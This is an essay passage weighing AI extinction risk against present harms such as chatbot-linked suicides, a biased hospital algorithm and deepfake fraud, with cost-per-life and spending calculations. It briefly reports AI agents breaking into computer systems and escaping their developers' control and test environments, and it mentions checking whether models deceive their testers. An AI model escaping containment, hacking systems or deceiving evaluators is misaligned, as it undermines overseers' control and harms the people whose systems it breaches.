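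Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but he too wants action against AI companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (September 2026), he called a proposed boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI "a good start" and suggested that Congress might act next.

Newport also argues, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that the idea of superintelligence causes harm in a different way, by making developers careless. He reasons that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will worry less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He says the company gave the agents dangerous tools, removed restrictions and confined them poorly because it wanted a high score on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence.

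This version does not depend on what the public hears, so neither the headline experiments nor the list of state laws counts against it. But the evidence for it is thin. Newport relies on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before going public. A company that cared only about beating its competitors could have run the same test.

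## How to weigh the long-run concern against present harms

Concern about superintelligence does not seem to have taken much attention from present harms, but governments, companies and donors still have to decide how much money and effort each deserves. That decision depends on how much good further effort would do and on what people owe to those who suffer the harm, so surveys and lists of laws cannot settle it.

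### Three present harms

Some people who confide in chatbots are ill or suicidal. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

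Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, but a growing number of lawsuits allege that ChatGPT made things worse. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) describes seven suits in California that blame ChatGPT for contributing to four suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. That week Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). These suits make allegations and do not prove that the chatbot caused a death.

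Automated decisions can harm people who never use a chatbot. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated that cost as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underrated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those it picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The same mistake can occur wherever developers train a system to predict a convenient substitute for what matters. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the 2019 study as an example of discrimination by AI.

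AI also makes fraud more convincing. Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

### Criteria for comparing them

Six questions help to compare harms as different as these with a possible extinction:

- **Size:** How many people would suffer, and how badly?
- **Probability:** Present harms are already happening, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from below 1 percent to more than 95 percent.
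- **Effect of extra effort:** How much would more money or work change the outcome?
- **Number already working on it:** The first few researchers on a problem can usually take the most promising work, so a neglected problem may offer more to the next one.
- **Reversibility:** A hospital can correct its list of patients and a firm may recover stolen money. Nobody can reverse a suicide, and extinction would leave no one to repair anything.
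- **Who bears the harm:** Does it fall on people who chose the risk and gain from it, or on others?

The effect of extra effort matters more than a problem's size or probability, because a problem that nobody can affect deserves no effort, however large it is. Size and probability alone would put extinction first almost automatically, since a 5 percent chance of losing 8.2 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 410 million deaths.

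Present harms have a clear advantage because people can measure whether a remedy works. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update cut ChatGPT's undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, responses met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But nobody has even a rough measurement of how much any project has reduced the chance of extinction.

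### Counting only people alive today

The case for reducing the risk of extinction does not have to include future generations. About 8.2 billion people are alive now. If a project cuts the chance that they all die by 0.01 percentage points, it saves this many lives in expectation:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

"In expectation" means on average over many gambles of the same kind. In any single case, the project most likely makes no difference, but there is a very small chance that it saves everyone.

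It is also uncertain whether the project would achieve the cut at all. If it has only a one in a hundred chance of doing so, the figure falls to 8,200 lives. Suppose the project costs $1 billion:

| Chance of achieving the cut | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 820,000 | about $1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,200 | about $122,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | about $12 million |

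American agencies generally consider a safety measure worthwhile if it costs less than about $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the project is an excellent investment at odds of 1 in 100 and a slightly bad one at 1 in 10,000.

The project can pass this test and still do less good than work on present harms. If the project has a 1 in 100 chance of success, spending $1 billion on crisis support for chatbot users would do more good than the project if it prevented 10,000 deaths, but less if it prevented 1,000. The ranking also depends on the project's chance of success, which is the number people know least about.

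Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should leave future generations out of decisions about how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who think improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do, often defend this spending by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today to reduce the risk, which a democratic government cannot adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

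### An estimate of justified spending

The economist Charles Jones makes a detailed calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

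His model assumes that AI development goes ahead and that the danger comes once, at the end of a fixed period. Until then, society can spend part of its income on reducing it. In terms of yearly spending, the remaining risk is:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

- δ is the risk of extinction if society spends nothing. Jones's central value is 1 percent.
- φ is the share of the risk that any amount of money could remove: 50 percent.
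- ξ is the share of that removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove: 50 percent.
- T is the number of years before the danger comes: 10.
- s is the share of GDP that society spends on the problem each year.

More spending leaves less to consume, and each further dollar removes less risk. Jones looks for the point where the two sides balance, counting only the welfare of people alive now. With his central values it is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Other assumptions give different answers:

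| Change from the central values | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1 percent, while in a third the best amount was zero.

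A short rule explains the zeros. Jones first works out what removing all of the removable risk would be worth to people, measured in years of GDP. With his central values this is 0.6. Spending nothing is best if the following product is below 1:

ξ × T × value of removing the risk

With the central values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product falls to 0.3 and society should spend nothing. The same happens if money is much less effective than he assumes. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole model and still reject the spending.

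ξ is the weakest of the inputs, because no one has observed how much extinction risk a given sum removes. Bareis and colleagues complain that numerical models of existential risk create "an aura of perceived objectivity, precision and truth". A figure such as 15.8 percent invites this criticism, though Jones publishes the assumptions that would change it. His model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for setting a budget.

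The model also compares spending on AI risk with ordinary consumption, not with spending on other harms. One percent of American GDP is about $850 per person a year. If that money came from consumption in general, suicide prevention and fraud investigation would not have to be cut. AI risk and present harms compete directly only when a fixed budget has to cover both.

### Why extinction would be bad

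Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad, and the answer affects how much weight extinction should get. Some think it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involved. Jan Narveson, for instance, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if the species died out as a result.

Others think the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future human life. Some philosophers add the loss of art and science, or of the only beings known to act for moral reasons.

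A few philosophers, such as David Benatar, think a world without people would be better because it would contain no human suffering. Almost all of them still oppose killing anyone to bring it about, so they too would condemn a machine that wiped out humanity by force.

The figure of 820,000 lives is therefore relevant on all of these views, and it covers almost everything that matters to someone who cares only about suffering and early death. That person would also see extinction as less special. Killing the last 1 percent of humanity would add 82 million deaths to a disaster that had already killed more than 8 billion, and preventing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would be worth about a tenth as much as preventing extinction. Someone who agrees with Parfit would focus much more on the case where nobody survives.

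People also disagree about what "human" means. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines that replaced us. People who want to prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether a future with only machines would count as extinction.

### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes can justify anything. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. If all of them count, a project with a 1 in 10^48 chance of securing that future is worth 10^10 lives in expectation, more than everyone alive today. The same reasoning could justify paying a fraudster any sum if the promised reward were large enough.

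Counting only living people avoids the worst of this, because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake. The probabilities are also less extreme. A one in a hundred chance of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is a one in a million chance of saving everyone, and regulators do act on risks to individuals of about that size. But if 300 million people each face a separate one in a million risk of cancer, removing it will almost certainly save some of them, about 300 on average, while the project against extinction will almost certainly save nobody. People who want to be confident of doing some good therefore have a reason to prefer work on present harms, even if it saves somewhat fewer lives in expectation.

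A more practical objection is that nobody knows which efforts help. Safety research, for example, could make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 0.5 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The chance of harm halves the project's expected benefit, from 8,200 lives to 4,100. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero. Defenders can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to learn more, for example by testing safety methods on weaker systems. That is sensible, but it is a better argument for research and testing than for spending large sums on any one plan.

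Comparing totals also leaves out the claims of particular people. When miners are trapped underground, rescuers spend far more to reach them than it would take to prevent as many deaths elsewhere, and few people object. Some philosophers defend this by comparing individual claims one at a time instead of adding them up. A suicidal teenager may face a very high risk of death this month, while the project with a one in a hundred chance of success lowers each living person's own risk by one in a million. On this view the teenager's claim is stronger, however many people the project would help.

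The usual reply is that people who die in a catastrophe are as real as the teenager, although nobody can name them in advance. Comparing claims one at a time would also make it hard to justify road safety or vaccination, where each person gains a little and nobody knows whose life the measure will save. But the reply does not cover debts. A company whose product has injured someone owes that person compensation, and it cannot cancel the debt by spending the money on a more efficient way to save lives.

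People harmed now also did not consent. The patients the hospital program passed over did not agree to be part of it, and most could not have known it existed. This is a serious complaint about justice, but it also applies to the risk of extinction, which a few companies would be imposing on everyone, including people who will never use their products. Lack of consent is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding which danger to address first. Jones's model cannot show who should pay, because it treats society as one average person who bears the risk, pays the cost and gets the benefit.

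### Ranking risks by evidence

El Louadi avoids expected values. In November 2025 he ranked AI risks by how good the evidence for them was and by how tractable they were, meaning how much people could do about them:

| Risk | Evidence | Timing | Tractability | Current impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Documented | Immediate | High | More than 300 million jobs at risk |
| Bias | Measured | Immediate | Medium | Affects 95% of generative AI deployments |
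| Concentration of power | Quantified | Ongoing | Low | Four firms control 90% of computing power |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | 5–10 years or more | Near zero | None observed |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | Unobserved | Unknown | Currently intractable | None observed |

He calls the first three risks observable and the last two speculative, and wants governments to concentrate on the observable ones. Bareis and colleagues similarly want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to who owns AI, what it runs on and how people use it now.

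Part of the ranking has become outdated within a year. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence of a first step towards self-improvement. "None observed" is still true of misaligned superintelligence, but only because no superintelligence exists. Weaker systems have already escaped their developers' control, as in the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Some insiders also expect the danger within three years rather than five to ten. The list of observable risks also omits injury to vulnerable users, which has since led to dozens of lawsuits.

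The ranking also had problems from the start. "Jobs at risk" is a forecast, so the first row is partly speculative. El Louadi says elsewhere in the paper that standard techniques have made current AI much safer and that today's alignment problems are highly tractable. It is therefore odd to rate work on aligning later systems as almost hopeless, unless nothing learned from current systems will carry over.

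He argues that sixty years without a self-improving machine should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Those years would be stronger evidence if machines had been able to do AI research for most of that time. Similarly, the absence of plane crashes before 1903 did not show that flying was safe. Dividing effort according to evidence works well for harms that have already happened, but it gives no weight to a first disaster until it is too late to prevent it.

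### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether the two concerns are separate. Most writers on existential risk describe a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. She argues a catastrophe could also be accumulative. Many smaller harms would gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived caused a permanent collapse.

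Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens more closely, which provokes resistance and then more surveillance. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and after years of disinformation they don't trust any official account of what is happening. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

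Weakening several safeguards at once can make a country much more likely to collapse. Suppose a country recovers from a blackout as long as at least one of its banks, news media and government still functions. If each fails independently in one in ten blackouts, all three fail together in one in 1,000. If years of fraud, disinformation and unemployment raise each chance to one in two, all three fail in one in eight, so collapse becomes 125 times as likely even though no single harm has destroyed the country.

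This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions go on working but no longer need people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario the institutions stop working.

Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, and connections between countries helped to spread vaccines as well as the virus. Her scenario explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe requires.

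She also considers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. She agrees that the complexity is real, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations that could give early warning. Nobody yet knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, and she accepts that methods for calculating the combined risk still have to be developed. This makes it hard to test her claim that the accumulative route is no less plausible than the decisive one.

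Even so, a modest chance that she is right gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about present harms that weaken whole institutions, such as attacks on power grids or the loss of trusted news. That reason applies much less to a biased hospital program or a chatbot that encourages a suicide. Those deserve attention for the sake of the people they hurt, whether or not they make a collapse more likely.

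### Shared measures and real conflicts

Some measures would help with both concerns. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Incident reporting would help both the central overseer and the sector bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor, where it classed the alleged suicides and other harms linked to ChatGPT as an AI incident. The same kind of monitor can record an agent that breaks out of its test environment. But a monitor that draws on news articles misses whatever companies keep to themselves, so requiring companies to report incidents would reveal more.

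Independent audits can also cover both present harms and long-run risks. An auditor with access to a company's records could check how its chatbot responds to suicidal users and whether its newest model deceives the people testing it. Technical safeguards developed for present harms sometimes apply to long-run risks too. OpenAI uses methods for recognising risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over the course of a conversation, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

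In other cases, the two concerns require different expertise or policies. An expert on discrimination in lending may know little about containing an AI agent that hacks computer systems, so a regulator with money for only one more specialist has to choose between the two fields. A pause in training more powerful models would not help people whom existing models already harm.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a harder case. It lets outside researchers examine the model for bias and smaller firms compete with the largest ones, but nobody can recall the model if it later proves dangerous. Keeping the most capable models in a few closely guarded laboratories makes them easier to control but adds to the concentration of power that El Louadi counts among the harms already happening. Similarly, scanning private conversations for signs of a planned attack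 could prevent a disaster but would increase the surveillance that Kasirzadeh fears.
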